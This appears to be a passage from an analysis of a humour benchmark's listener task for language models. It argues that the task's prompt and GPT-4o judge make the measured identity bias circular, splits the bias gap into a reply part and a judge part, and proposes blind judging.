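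The listener task in the humour benchmark has a deeper problem, because identity is part of both the prompt and the judging. The prompt includes instructions to reply in character and a warning against generic replies, and the judge sees both people's profiles alongside the reply. One of the judge's three criteria is character consistency, which gives 1 to generic responses and 5 to replies that show "sophisticated intersectional understanding". If the model plays a blind Mexican woman and simply laughs at a pun about a restaurant, its reply risks a low score for being generic. A reply that mentions her blindness or nationality is more likely to score well.

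The benchmark is circular because it prompts the model for replies that depend on identity and scores them higher for it, and the results then present that dependence as a finding about the model. The main gap excludes character consistency, but the instruction to the model affects all three criteria. Kim and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's scores as judge in this task with those of Llama 3 and human annotators. If the annotators used the same rubric and saw the same profiles, their agreement would show that people apply the rubric as GPT-4o does, but it wouldn't make the rubric less circular.

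The judge may also react to the profiles directly. GPT-4o was one of the models that read more malice into a joke when a White speaker told it to a Black listener, so it might well score an identical reply differently depending on whose name is on it. A designer can test this with an identity swap on the judge. Write $J(r, p)$ for the score that the judge gives reply $r$ when it sees profiles $p$. Let $r_P$ and $r_M$ be the replies written for the privileged and the marginalised listener, and $P$ and $M$ the profiles that go with them. The published gap then splits into two parts:

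$$J(r_P, P) - J(r_M, M) = \big[J(r_P, P) - J(r_M, P)\big] + \big[J(r_M, P) - J(r_M, M)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the two replies under the same profiles, so it reflects what the tested model wrote. The second compares the same reply under different profiles, so it reflects only the judge. If the gap in acceptance were 0.6 points and the second bracket were 0.4, two-thirds of the apparent bias would come from GPT-4o's judging, whichever model wrote the replies.

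Swapping profiles works only for replies that don't mention the listener's identity, since a reply that begins "as a blind woman" makes no sense next to a sighted man's profile. Hiding the profiles from the judge avoids most of this difficulty. A judge can usually tell from the joke and the reply whether the listener enjoyed the joke, so scoring humour acceptance blind would lose little. Character consistency can't be scored blind, because the judge has to see the identity label to decide how well the reply fits it.
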